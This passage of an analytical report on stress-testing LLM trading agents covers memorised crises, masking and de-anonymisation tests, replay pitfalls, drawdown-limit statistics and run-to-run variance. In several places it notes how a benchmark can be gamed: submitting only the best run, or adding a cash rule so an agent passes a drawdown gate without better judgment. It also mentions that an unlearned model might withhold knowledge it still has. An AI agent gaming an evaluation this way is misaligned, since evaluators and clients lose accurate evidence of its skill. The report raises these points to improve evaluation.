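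A stronger remedy is *masking*, which replaces names and dates with codes. Simple masking often fails because the model can infer what was masked from the remaining text. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-FIN, a trading benchmark that gives the model much less information. It covers the 300 large companies in China's CSI 300 index and provides only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The evaluator can show real names and dates, hide either, or hide both. With both hidden, a company might appear as "asset_0006" and a date as "day_+12". Each company's code stays the same during a run, so the agent can track its holdings, but changes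 between runs, so the agent can't learn over time which company a code stands for. When the agent requests data through one of its tools, the software translates the code into the real company, looks up the figures and translates the answer back.

To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models the masked data a trading agent would see and asked them to identify the company and date. Each model tried 200 cases.

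| What the attacker had to identify | Best of ten attackers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Company, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Company, within five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date, to within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Company within five guesses *and* date within 7 days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the last row and treat the masked data as nearly clean. That seems fair for a test of stock picking, where a model must identify both the company and the date to profit from memory. In a market crisis, the date may be enough, because an agent that recognises March 2020 can predict that nearly all shares will soon recover. The best attacker found the approximate date eight times as often as chance. The test dates came from 2024 to 2026, so they included none of PortBench's three crises, which would probably be easier to recognise. For example, the VIX had its highest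 close ever, nearly 83, on 16 March 2020.

To mask PortBench's 2020 window, an evaluator would therefore also have to hide or rescale the VIX, interest rates and news. But a good agent needs those inputs to detect that its usual hedges have stopped working. Before relying on any mask, the evaluator should run the attacker test on the crisis itself, using the model that will trade. The mask has failed if the model identifies the date, but some risk remains even if it doesn't, because a different prompt might still lead the model to recall the crisis.

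Masking changed how the agents in KTD-FIN behaved. In one test, the model Step-3.5-Flash received a list of shares and the state of its account, but no prices. It traded and lost 0.16% when given the real stock codes, but kept all its money in cash when the codes were hidden. When it also had market data, masking changed the reasons it gave for its choices. With names visible, it recommended the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and cited a price jump on a particular October day, which it could not have learned from the data it received. With names hidden, it wrote about recent returns and volatility.

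The effect on profits was smaller. With market data and research tools, Step-3.5-Flash's median return was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without. Three other models did worse without names, by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points over test periods of about two months. This is consistent with memory helping, but masking also removes legitimate knowledge, such as what Moutai sells. Without names, the annual turnover of one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, also more than tripled, from 21 to 74 times the portfolio's value. The main drawback of masking is that the evaluator may be testing an agent that behaves quite differently from the one customers will use.

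The main KTD-FIN test ran ten models on masked data from January 2024 to April 2026. Their returns ranged from −24% to +85%, and five beat the index's 37%. Zhu and colleagues split each return into three parts: the rise in the market, a preference for certain types of share, such as those that had recently risen, and the choice of individual companies. For Qwen3.6-Plus, these parts averaged 41.8, 29.2 and −0.7 percentage points across repeated runs, so its profit came from the market and its preferred types of share. Nine of the ten models lost money through their choice of companies, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 points. High returns were therefore weak evidence of skill, even though masking had largely controlled for memory. Maximum drawdowns ranged from 16% to 50%, and few clients would accept the largest of these losses.

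### Changing the history or the model

Evaluators can also keep the company names and change the events. Li and colleagues did this for ten large US companies on 30 dates each, between January 2022 and June 2023. They rewrote or removed news, replaced prices with averages or random movements, and altered financial indicators. The five agents left between 69% and 82% of their predictions unchanged, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the agents were reciting what they remembered. But an agent that recommends buying in almost every situation would also rarely change its predictions. Repeating the experiment on dates after the training cutoff would help separate the two explanations, because the agents could not have remembered those events.

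The most useful alteration for a stress test is probably a false ending. The evaluator could replay real data until 20 March 2020, then let prices fall for another month. An agent that relies on memory would keep buying because it expects the rebound. But an agent might also buy after large falls on principle, as some investors do, so the evaluator should repeat the run with the date disguised and see whether the buying stops. The main drawback is having to invent plausible prices and news. Borrowing daily returns from October 2008 would keep the links between shares and bonds realistic, but it wouldn't help with cryptocurrencies, which did not exist then. The evaluator also has to defend the invented data to anyone who doubts it.

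Li and colleagues' remedy, a system called FactFin, has the model write trading rules as code instead of making each decision itself. They report that FactFin's Sharpe ratio on new data was 1.4 times that of the best alternative. However, an evaluator assessing an agent that makes its own decisions would learn little from testing one that writes rules.

A cleaner solution is to test a model trained only on text from before the crisis. Several research groups have trained series of such models, each with a later cutoff. A model whose text ends in 2019 cannot remember the pandemic if its developers dated the text correctly. But these research models are much smaller than commercial ones, and companies don't sell versions of their latest models with a 2019 cutoff. The test would rule out memory of the crisis, but it would evaluate a different agent. Training a commercial model to forget the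 crisis is no substitute. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no one can tell from such a model's answers alone whether it has lost the information or learned to withhold it.

If none of these remedies is practical, the evaluator can at least estimate how much memory contributes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking the model separately whether it recalls which way each price moved, then checking whether its forecasts are better where its recall is stronger. This needs many forecasts and a mix of remembered and forgotten dates. PortBench's 2020 window has only 17 decision dates, and a model may remember all of them. An easier check is to search the agent's explanations for facts that were not in its inputs, such as that October price jump. Finding one proves contamination, but an agent can also use its memory without mentioning it.

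### Waiting for a crisis the model has not read about

Data from after the training cutoff avoid most of these problems. StockBench, for example, replays March to June 2025 for 20 large US companies, a period chosen to fall after the training of the models it first tested. Most of those models struggled to beat an investor who simply held the shares. The period includes the tariff shock of April 2025, so it was a clean stress test for those models, but it is becoming less clean as newer models are trained on data that cover the tariffs. Zhu and colleagues point out that each new model leaves less data from after its cutoff to test on, and that models with different cutoffs may have no suitable period in common.

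Live trading gives the strongest protection, because nobody yet knows what will happen. Several benchmarks do this, usually with simulated money:

- DeepFund gives models live market data and lets them manage a small portfolio of US shares.
- LiveTradeBench ran 21 models for 50 trading days in 2025 on US shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on future events.
- Agent Market Arena compares combinations of models and agent designs on shares and cryptocurrencies. The design affected results more than the choice of model.
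- AI-Trader covers US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and its agents have to find their own information.

At least one live test has covered a real shock. DeepFund's published trial ran from 17 March to 17 April 2025, so its nine models faced the tariff announcement without knowing that a rebound would follow. The S&P 500 lost about 7% over those weeks, and strong models of the time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money. This is valuable evidence, but it comes from one month, a few shares and models that are now old. No published live test appears to cover a decline as long as the one in 2022.

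Zhao and colleagues also ran six models in PortBench's live mode, with daily decisions from 16 to 31 July 2026. The models' average CEPS ranged from 0.26 to 0.42. Twelve trading days are too few to test behaviour in a crisis. The scores also can't show how much memory helped in the historical windows, because the live run used a different reference for portfolio weights. The other four models were unavailable through their providers' interfaces at the time. This is a common risk in live testing, since a provider may replace a model before a crisis arrives.

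The best-known crises are contaminated, while clean data are recent and may contain no crisis. The best compromise is probably to test the agent on both the famous crises, which are severe, and the largest shock since the model's cutoff, which is cleaner, and to report the results separately. Similar results would be reassuring but far from conclusive, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample from after the cutoff has little power to distinguish skill from memory. Before using the recent shock, the evaluator should also ask the model about it, since the stated cutoff may be wrong.

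### Running a fair replay

A model with no memory of the crisis could still benefit from a careless replay. On each decision date, the evaluator should:

1. give the agent only information that an investor could have had at that moment;
2. offer only assets that the investor could have traded that day;
3. fill the agent's orders at a price from after the decision;
4. deduct trading costs;
5. value the portfolio every day until the next decision, with a fixed rule for missing prices.

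Economic data are a common source of errors in the first step. PortBench takes its economic figures from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED dates each monthly figure to the first day of the month it describes, so the US inflation figure for June 2022 is dated 1 June, although the government published it on 13 July. A replay that used this date as the release date would reveal the figure six weeks early.

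Data revisions cause a similar problem. The US government first reported that employers had cut 701,000 jobs in March 2020 and later raised the figure to about 1.4 million. Using an archive of the original releases, such as FRED's sister database ALFRED, avoids this. If the agent can search the web, its search tool must also exclude anything published after the decision date.

PortBench fills orders at the *next close*, the closing price on the trading day after the decision. This prevents the agent from trading at a price it has already seen. The delay hardly matters in calm markets, but in March 2020 it could decide the result. An agent that chose to sell shares after the close on Thursday 12 March would have sold them 9% higher at Friday's close. Had it decided a day later, it would have sold them 12% lower at Monday's close. If the shares made up 30% of the portfolio, Monday's fall alone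 would have cost 3.6% of the portfolio's value, more than a third of the conservative client's drawdown tolerance. KTD-FIN fills orders at the next day's opening price, which on that Monday was about 7% below Friday's close. The evaluator should try both rules and shift the decision day to see whether either changes the verdict.

PortBench charges 5 basis points in commission and 10 in *slippage*, the difference between the expected price and the one the trader gets. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, so a 1,000-dollar trade costs 1.50 dollars. This is reasonable for large funds in normal conditions but probably too low for many assets in a panic, when dealers demand a wider margin. An agent that traded half its portfolio's value every week for the 17 weeks of the 2020 window would lose about 1.3% of the portfolio to costs at PortBench's rate, but 8.5% at a rate of 1%. Keeping the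 rate fixed therefore overstates the returns of agents that trade heavily in a crisis. Zhao and colleagues also note that their replay ignores limits on how much an investor can sell and the effect of the agent's own orders on prices. These omissions matter a great deal for a large fund, though little for a small account.

PortBench calculates every Sharpe ratio with a risk-free rate of 4%. US short-term rates were close to zero for most of the 2015–16 and 2020 windows, and below 4% for most of the 2022 window. Using 4% when the true rate is lower reduces every portfolio's Sharpe ratio, and the reduction is largest for the least volatile portfolios. The table compares two hypothetical portfolios over a year when the true rate is 0.2%.

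| Portfolio | Return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio at 4% | Sharpe ratio at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3% | 8% | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Bold | 5% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The bold portfolio ranks first under the fixed rate but second under the true one. Evaluators can avoid this misranking by using the actual Treasury bill rate on each date. Maximum drawdown is unaffected because its calculation doesn't use a risk-free rate.

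Trading rules can matter as much as costs. Most mainland Chinese shares cannot move more than 10% in a day, and once a share has fallen that far there may be no buyers. KTD-FIN therefore rejects orders to sell at the lower limit and orders to buy at the upper one. It also applies the Chinese rule that investors cannot sell a share on the day they bought it. A replay of 2015 with mainland shares would need the same rules, because without them an agent could sell at prices that real investors could not get.

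The replay needs a rule for valuing assets with missing prices, as well as for trading them. If a holding worth 5% of the portfolio stops trading and the replay carries its last price forward, the portfolio shows no loss on it until trading resumes. If the holding reopens 60% lower, the portfolio loses 3% in one day. If trading resumes only after the window ends, the drawdown gate never records the loss. It seems safer to refuse orders in the halted asset and report the drawdown twice, once with the asset at its last price and once with a large markdown.

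### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Contamination will usually help an agent stay within the drawdown limit, because it can sell before a crash it remembers. But if it remembers the recovery more clearly than the fall, it may hold its shares throughout the fall and exceed the limit.

Memory's effect on whether an agent meets a decision-quality threshold depends on the reference used to score it. Memory would tend to raise a score measured against the hindsight reference in PortBench's May version, but it can lower one measured against the October version's lookback reference. On 23 March 2020, the S&P 500 had lost about 30% over the previous 60 trading days, so the lookback reference for a fund tracking it was −1, the most pessimistic view possible. An agent that remembered the rebound and answered +1 would score zero for that asset. In the long decline of 2022, past returns mostly supported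 the same view as memory, so memory could have raised the score. Because the effect can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for contamination by deducting a fixed amount.

For the drawdown gate, a failure on a remembered crisis is generally stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose that, without memory, a sound agent would pass a test 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. A pass is then three times as likely from the sound agent, and a failure is seven times as likely from the unsound one. If memory turns half of the failures into passes, the pass rates rise to 95% and 65%, so a pass is only about 1.5 times as likely from the sound agent. The failure rates fall to 5% and 35%, so a failure is still seven times as likely from the unsound one.

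Lopez-Lira and colleagues would object to this reasoning. They argue that when a model has seen the outcome, good and bad forecasts are equally uninformative, because the model may be imitating what people believed at the time. They are right unless we make some assumption about how memory affects the agent. A model's memory can also be wrong, and *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that confidently misremembering nearby facts harmed models' forecasts most, more than remembering nothing did.

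A failure is still stronger evidence than a pass if false memories do a moderate amount of harm. If they also turn one in ten would-be passes into failures, a failure is still 2.7 times as likely from the unsound agent, while a pass is only 1.4 times as likely from the sound one. This would no longer hold if memory did more harm than good, but the experiments on trading and forecasting mostly suggest that it does more good. In PortBench's October version, all ten models broke the conservative drawdown limit in at least one crisis that they had probably read about. Nine of the ten passed under the balanced profile, but those passes are a weaker reason for confidence than the failures are for concern.

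## Setting a drawdown limit and knowing its error rate

The comparison of passes and failures above assumed that a sound agent meets the drawdown limit 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. In a real test, those rates depend on the limit, the length of the windows and the volatility of the agent's portfolio. An evaluator can estimate them before running the agent. Luck has a large effect on whether an agent meets PortBench's strictest limit.

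### The rule and the case for it

Maximum drawdown compares each day's portfolio value with the highest value so far. If *V* is the value on a given day and *M* is the highest value up to and including that day, then

maximum drawdown = the largest value of (*M* − *V*) / *M* in the window.

The table applies this to eight weekly values.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
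| Value | 100 | 104 | 98 | 101 | 93 | 96 | 106 | 97 |
| Highest so far | 100 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 106 | 106 |
| Fall from the peak | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 7.7% | 0% | 8.5% |

The maximum drawdown is 10.6%, reached in week 4. An evaluator who checked only weeks 0, 3 and 6 would see portfolio values of 100, 101 and 106 and record no drawdown, so a fair replay values the portfolio every day. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live benchmark of trading agents, calculates maximum drawdown with the same formula and updates it daily.

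In PortBench, an agent passes if its maximum drawdown in each of the three stress windows is at most 10% under the conservative profile, 20% under the balanced one and 35% under the aggressive one. Each window begins with a new portfolio held in cash, and Zhao and colleagues count its starting value as the first peak.

Such a rule is attractive mainly because it's hard to dispute. Anyone with the agent's trades and a price record will get the same figure, and a developer can't explain away a 14% loss by saying the agent had good reasons. Clients also understand the rule, and it protects them from losses that are hard to reverse. A portfolio that falls 10% needs an 11% gain to recover, but one that falls 35% needs 54%. Trading firms use similar rules for human traders. Several large hedge funds reportedly cut a trader's capital after a loss of about 5% and close the account before the loss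 reaches 10%.

If the client can't afford to lose more than 10%, it doesn't matter whether a larger loss came from bad luck or bad judgment. But an evaluator replays old crises to predict what the agent will do in the next one, and a result that depended on luck is a poor predictor.

### How much luck decides

Suppose an agent has no skill and its portfolio follows a random walk with no trend, where each day's move is independent of the last and a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size. The drawdown is zero whenever the portfolio sets a new high. Below the high, a losing day increases the drawdown and a winning day reduces it, but never below zero, because any further gain sets another high. The drawdown behaves like a random walk that bounces off a floor at zero. Paul Lévy proved this for Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and *Results on the Supremum of Fractional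 Brownian Motion* (2009) describes his theorem as one of the fundamental results in the field.

A walk that bounces off zero is always as far from zero as some ordinary walk that can move freely in both directions. The drawdown stays below a limit *h* exactly when that ordinary walk stays in the corridor between −*h* and +*h*. The chance of this is

P(maximum drawdown < *h*) = (4/π) × Σ [(−1)ᵏ / (2k+1)] × exp(−(2k+1)²π²σ²*T* / (8*h*²)),

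where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, σ is annual volatility and *T* is the length of the window in years.

With a limit of 10%, volatility of 12% and a window of seven months (0.583 years), the exponent for k = 0 is π² × 0.0144 × 0.583 / 0.08 = 1.036. The first term is therefore 4/π × e^(−1.036) = 4/π × 0.355 = 0.45. The later terms are negligible here, so the chance of passing is 45%. The table repeats the calculation for PortBench's three window lengths and multiplies the results, which treats the windows as independent.

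| Annual volatility | China shock, 7 months | COVID crash, 4 months | 2022 decline, 8 months | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 99% | 92% | 86% |
| 8% | 80% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 10% | 62% | 83% | 56% | 29% |
| 12% | 45% | 70% | 39% | 12% |
| 16% | 20% | 44% | 16% | 1% |

None of these agents has any skill, but their chances of passing range from 1% to 86%. The chance depends only on the ratio of the limit to the volatility, so an agent with 12% volatility and a 15% limit has the same 56% chance as one with 8% volatility and a 10% limit. For a 90% chance of passing all three windows, the limit must be about 1.8 times the annual volatility.

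The same theory gives the expected time before an agent without skill breaks the limit. *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024) gives the distribution of the time until a random walk with volatility σ first suffers a drawdown of size *h*. This time averages *h*²/σ², which for a 10% limit is about 8 months at 12% annual volatility and 19 months at 8%. An agent may therefore pass a short test but break the limit a few months later.

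Skill reduces drawdowns less than one might expect. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated thousands of portfolios with known Sharpe ratios. Over one year, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 had a median maximum drawdown of 0.77 times its annual volatility, and one in ten runs exceeded 1.32 times. At 12% volatility, that means a median of 9.2%, with one run in ten exceeding 15.8%. By the formula above, an agent with no skill and 8% volatility has a median of 9.2%, with one run in ten exceeding 15.7%, so a drawdown gate would hardly distinguish between them. Even at a Sharpe ratio of 2, which very few professionals sustain, an agent with 12% volatility would break a 10% limit in more than one year in ten.

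The formula also helps interpret PortBench's results. The next table shows how often agents without skill would pass, calculated from the ten models' average volatility in 2024, the calm year.

| Profile | Average volatility, 2024 | Limit | Chance of passing with no skill | Models that passed, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9.7% | 10% | 32% | 0 of 10 |
| Balanced | 12.3% | 20% | 84% | 9 of 10 |
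| Aggressive | 14.7% | 35% | 99% | 10 of 10 |

The drawdown limit is 3.5 times as high for the aggressive profile as for the conservative one, but volatility is only 1.5 times as high. The limits alone would therefore produce most of the difference in pass rates, so that difference doesn't show that the models handle crises better when told to invest aggressively. The conservative result is worse than one would expect from the 32%, but all ten models faced the same three markets, so their failures are not independent evidence.

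Volatility is only partly luck, because the agent chooses its portfolio. Nine of the ten models broke the conservative profile's exposure limits at every decision in 2024, and the tenth did so at nine of its eleven decisions. They were taking too much risk for that client before any crisis began. The gate is a reasonable way to catch this, but an evaluator could catch it more easily by checking the holdings.

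### What real crises do to these numbers

The formula assumes that the market has no trend, which is wrong for windows chosen because prices fell. An equal-weight portfolio had a negative Sharpe ratio in all three of PortBench's stress windows, so an agent that held a mix of assets had a lower chance of passing than the table suggests.

Volatility also changes in a crisis. Under the balanced profile, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest volatility of the ten models in 2024, at 9.7%, but the deepest drawdown in the 2020 window, at 22.2%. If its volatility had stayed at 9.7%, the chance of a drawdown that deep in four months would have been about one in 7,000, so its portfolio must have been much more volatile in 2020, whether because the market changed or because the model chose different assets. An evaluator who uses the formula should try volatilities from past crises as well as from calm years.

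Large moves are more common than a random walk with normally distributed steps implies, and they come in clusters. Landolfi simulated strategies that make frequent small gains and occasional large losses, as selling insurance does. At a Sharpe ratio of 1 over three years, their one-in-ten drawdown was about a third deeper than under the normal distribution. But their median drawdown was slightly shallower, at 1.05 times annual volatility instead of 1.16. An evaluator with only three windows will probably see a drawdown close to the median, so a drawdown limit can favour the strategies whose worst losses are largest.

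Losses can also persist for weeks or months, as they did in 2022. In Landolfi's simulations, moderately persistent returns doubled the one-in-ten drawdown over three years, with daily volatility unchanged. Nearly all of the increase arose because the usual method of multiplying daily volatility by the square root of time understated volatility over longer periods. It would be sensible to calculate volatility from monthly returns too and use the higher figure.

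Two other assumptions matter less. PortBench records values only at the close, so it misses some falls within the day and passes slightly more agents than continuous monitoring would. The windows also aren't fully independent, because an agent tends to behave similarly in each one. If an evaluator considers volatilities of 8% and 12% equally likely, the chance of passing all three windows is 34%, whereas multiplying the average chances for each window gives 29%. Overall, the table probably overstates the chance of passing for an agent that stays invested through a crisis.

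### How much the verdict depends on the limit

A stricter limit fails more unsuitable agents but also more suitable ones. The table shows this for two agents without skill, assuming a client who would be comfortable with 8% volatility but not with 12%. The last column counts how many of PortBench's ten conservative portfolios would have passed at each limit, based on the drawdowns in the October version.

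| Limit | Agent with 8% volatility passes | Agent with 12% volatility passes | PortBench models that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 12% | 0 of 10 |
| 11% | 67% | 20% | 0 of 10 |
| 12% | 77% | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| 15% | 93% | 56% | 8 of 10 |
| 18% | 98% | 77% | 10 of 10 |

No drawdown limit does well at both accepting the suitable agent and rejecting the unsuitable one. A 10% limit rejects the suitable agent nearly half the time, and a 15% limit accepts the unsuitable one more than half the time.

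PortBench's headline result for the conservative profile, that no model passed, is also fragile. The worst drawdowns of Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite were 11.15%, 11.16% and 11.18%. With a limit of 11.1%, no model passes, and with 11.2%, these three do. The headline result is accurate, but it groups these three with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose worst drawdown was 17.7%.

Zhao and colleagues checked sensitivity by multiplying every limit by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which changed the results of 27 of 360 single-window checks (7.5%). A recount from their drawdown table shows that 23 of the 27 changes fall under the conservative profile, where they make up 19% of the checks. Raising the conservative limit from 10% to 12% changes 13 of 30 checks. No results change under the aggressive profile, because the deepest drawdown there was 19.8% and the limit was 35%. Every aggressive portfolio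 would have passed even the balanced limit. The aggressive limit was therefore too loose to distinguish between these models, and including its checks in the average makes the whole test look more stable than it is.

Adding windows makes a gate stricter even if the limit stays the same. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each window has a 42% chance of passing three and a 10% chance of passing eight. An evaluator who adds the later shocks discussed above should recalculate the error rate. The evaluator could allow a small breach in one window, provided they write this rule down in advance. The report should give each drawdown alongside the verdict so that readers can apply their own limit.

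### Running the same agent more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an agent's results depend on chance in the model as well as in the market. To measure this, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, had six models trade Bitcoin daily through 2025. Each day a model could buy with all its money, sell everything or do nothing, and it paid no trading costs. They ran each model five times with its *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness in its choice of words, at zero, which should in principle have made the runs identical. But tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer, and one different trade changes the portfolio that the model sees the next day.

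Any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro chose the same action only 36% to 48% of the time. One run lost nearly half its money, while others roughly broke even. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with 88% agreement between runs, but its returns still ranged from about +5% to −20%. Its worst run would fail the conservative limit and fail or nearly fail the balanced one, while its best run might pass either.

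All-or-nothing trades in a single volatile asset exaggerate the problem. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), where agents traded US stocks, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *EvolveTrade* (2026) reports smaller differences in tests of about a month. For three of its agents using GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation of returns over three runs was between 0.15 and 0.77 percentage points. PortBench's agents are probably more stable than the Bitcoin traders because they hold 73 assets on average in calm conditions. The published results can't confirm this, because the October version's 2,790 saved decisions are exactly enough for one run of each model under each profile in each period.

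Even modest variation between runs can make a single run unreliable. Suppose an agent's drawdown in each window averages 9%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. It would meet a 10% limit 75% of the time in one window and 42% of the time in all three. An evaluator who ran the agent once in each window would probably fail it, even though its average drawdown is within the limit in every window.

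Repeating the test improves the estimate of the failure rate, but slowly. After ten passes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty passes in a row lower that bound to about 10%. Alternatively, the evaluator could require that, say, nine runs in ten stay below the limit, and report the worst run separately.

Replaying the same crisis measures only the model's inconsistency. Thirty replays of March 2020 still test the agent on one crash, and its holdings may have suited that crash by chance. The evaluator also needs to know how many runs the developer made. An agent with a 30% chance of passing each run has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs, so a developer who submits only the best run can make a poor agent look acceptable.

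### Limits relative to a baseline

A fixed limit doesn't adjust for how hard the market was. Testers can instead compare the agent's drawdown with that of a simple portfolio over the same dates. In *StockBench* (2025), buying and holding the 20 test shares led to a maximum drawdown of 15.2%. All the tested models had smaller drawdowns, and the best had drawdowns between 11% and 14%. Every model would have failed a fixed 10% limit but passed a rule requiring a smaller drawdown than the buy-and-hold portfolio's.

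Neither verdict is satisfactory. A conservative client would still have lost more than 10%, and other investors' larger losses wouldn't make up for that. The relative rule is also easy to satisfy without making any judgment about the market. An agent that put 80% of its money into the baseline and kept 20% in cash would have had a drawdown of roughly 12%, within the range of the best models.

It seems best to use the fixed limit to decide whether the client can bear the loss, and the baseline to help explain it. Comparison with the baseline matters more when the evaluator is trying to separate an agent's decline from the effects of a hard market. If the evaluator wants a pass mark relative to the baseline, the baseline should respect the client's own limits. A conservative agent will nearly always lose less than an all-share portfolio in a crash, so beating one proves very little.

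### Other ways to measure a loss

Maximum drawdown depends on only two points, the peak and the lowest value after it. Other measures use different parts of the record. The last column shows their results for the eight weekly values above.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown | The deepest fall from an earlier peak | 10.6% |
| Maximum loss | The deepest fall below the starting value | 7% |
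| Conditional drawdown | The average of the worst drawdowns, here the worst quarter | 9.5% |
| Time under water | The longest gap between one high and the next | 5 weeks |

With a limit of 10%, this portfolio would fail on maximum drawdown but pass on maximum loss and conditional drawdown. *Maximum loss* suits a client who invests on the first day and cares about getting that money back. It penalizes an agent less for making a large gain and then losing it.

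*Conditional drawdown* averages drawdown over several days, so it is less sensitive to one bad price than maximum drawdown is. It also distinguishes an agent that spends one day 11% below its peak from one that spends three months there. Maximum drawdown treats the two as equal, although many clients would find the second much worse. The evaluator has to choose how many days to average. Averaging the worst 5% of days gives a figure close to the maximum, while averaging all of them would hide a short crash.

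PortBench's windows are too short to test *time under water*, which measures how long a strategy stays below its previous high. In Landolfi's simulations, the longest gap between highs for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 was typically about ten months over a three-year period, but PortBench's longest stress window lasts only eight months. Long gaps are also common by chance. When there is no trend, the time since the last peak follows the arcsine law (Martin, 2018, *Time since maximum of Brownian motion and asymmetric Lévy processes*), so the peak is most likely to come very early or very late. In about one window in five, an agent without skill will set its highest value in the first tenth of the period and never return to it.

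Maximum drawdown is still the most suitable pass/fail test for a client with a firm loss limit. The other measures are worth reporting alongside it and take almost no effort to calculate.

### When a drawdown suggests that something is broken

Professional traders face a related problem when a strategy they are already running loses money, because they must judge whether it has stopped working or is just unlucky. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2017) proposes a test in which the manager starts with the Sharpe ratio the strategy is supposed to have, then calculates how deep or long its current drawdown could be by chance.

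A strategy that has run for ten years has a 5% chance of being below its peak by more than 1.5 times its annual volatility divided by its Sharpe ratio. It also has a 5% chance of having been below its peak for more than 2.14 years divided by the square of its Sharpe ratio. At a Sharpe ratio of 1 and annual volatility of 12%, these thresholds are a fall of 18% and a little over two years. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the strategy has a 5% chance of having spent the last seven years or more below its peak.

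These thresholds are much looser than a conservative client's 10% limit. They show whether a drawdown is unusual for a sound strategy, which an evaluator can easily confuse with whether the client can accept it. A 12% drawdown may be quite normal for such a strategy and still exceed the client's limit.

When a drawdown exceeds the threshold, Rej and colleagues offer three explanations: the strategy was unlucky, its Sharpe ratio was never as high as the manager thought, or the random-walk model underestimates large falls. Their test can't distinguish bad luck from an inflated Sharpe ratio, but they argue it's better to err on the side of caution. They also think managers and investors tend to underestimate how bad a normal drawdown can be.

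The test needs a reliable Sharpe ratio, which new trading agents don't have. Landolfi calculates that a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. The same formula gives a standard error of 1.6 over seven months, which is too large to show whether an agent is excellent or worthless.

Landolfi's alternative is to resample actual returns, a method called the *block bootstrap*. An evaluator can adapt it to set a gate:

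1. Choose a simple portfolio that follows the client's instructions, and collect its daily returns over many years, including several crises.
2. Cut the returns into blocks long enough to keep clusters of volatile days together, such as a month each.
3. Draw blocks at random and join them into thousands of artificial windows of the required length.
4. Count how many of these windows break the client's limit.

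If the simple portfolio breaks the limit in 40% of artificial windows, the client's loss limit and asset limits are inconsistent, and changing the language model won't fix that. The conservative portfolio described earlier, which lost about 15% in 2022 without making a trade, suggests that PortBench's conservative profile has this problem. Because the method can only rearrange days that have already happened, Landolfi recommends also fitting a statistical model, which can produce worse days than any on record, and treating the gap between the two estimates as a measure of uncertainty.

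### Passing by holding cash

An agent that keeps everything in cash has no drawdown, so it passes any drawdown limit. Holding part of the portfolio in cash also makes passing more likely. If an agent with 12% volatility moves a third of its portfolio into cash, its volatility falls to 8%, and its chance of passing PortBench's three windows at the conservative limit rises from 12% to 56% without any improvement in judgment.

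A developer could achieve this with one sentence in the prompt. In Wang's experiments, adding a rule about cash reduced the share of stocks in a GPT-based agent's portfolio by 30.3 percentage points, and the effect appeared in all six pairs of runs. PortBench's exposure limits would not prevent it, because an all-cash portfolio complies with all three profiles.

Holding cash may be the right decision for a cautious client in a crisis, so the evaluator shouldn't treat it as cheating. But the gate doesn't measure the returns that holding cash gives up in normal times. One of PortBench's baselines, a minimum-variance portfolio, never fell more than 1.2% in 2024, but it lost 0.8% over the year while the equal-weight portfolio gained 10.8%.

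An agent can also invest normally until it has lost 9%, then sell everything and wait for the window to end. This would satisfy a 10% limit unless prices fell too far between two decisions. In the 2020 window, the agent would have sold during the crash and missed the recovery. Some clients would accept that trade-off, but they should know about it, and the drawdown figure alone doesn't show it.

The simplest defence is to report the agent's average cash holding and its return in the normal period next to its drawdown. A stronger one is to compare the agent with a mix of cash and the equal-weight portfolio that has the same maximum drawdown. Suppose the equal-weight portfolio fell 12% in a crisis and the agent fell 6%. A mix of half cash and half the equal-weight portfolio would also have fallen about 6%. If cash earned 5% in 2024, that mix would have returned about 7.9% for the year. An agent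 that returned 4% passed the drawdown test, but its client would have earned more by holding the mix.

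## Setting a threshold for decision quality

An agent can meet a 10% drawdown limit by selling everything after a 9% loss, or by never buying anything. To find out whether either choice was sensible at the time, an evaluator has to score the decision itself. This is harder than measuring a loss because there is no record of what the agent should have done.

### What to fix before scoring

Suppose an agent sold half of its client's shares on 9 March 2020. The sale looks reasonable if the client needed the money in June, but poor if the client was saving for retirement thirty years away. The judgment might also depend on whether the agent knew that oil prices had collapsed that morning, and on how much cash the client's instructions allowed it to hold. Before scoring any decision, the evaluator therefore has to specify the information the agent had, the objective and its time horizon, the constraints,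 and a reference decision to compare against.

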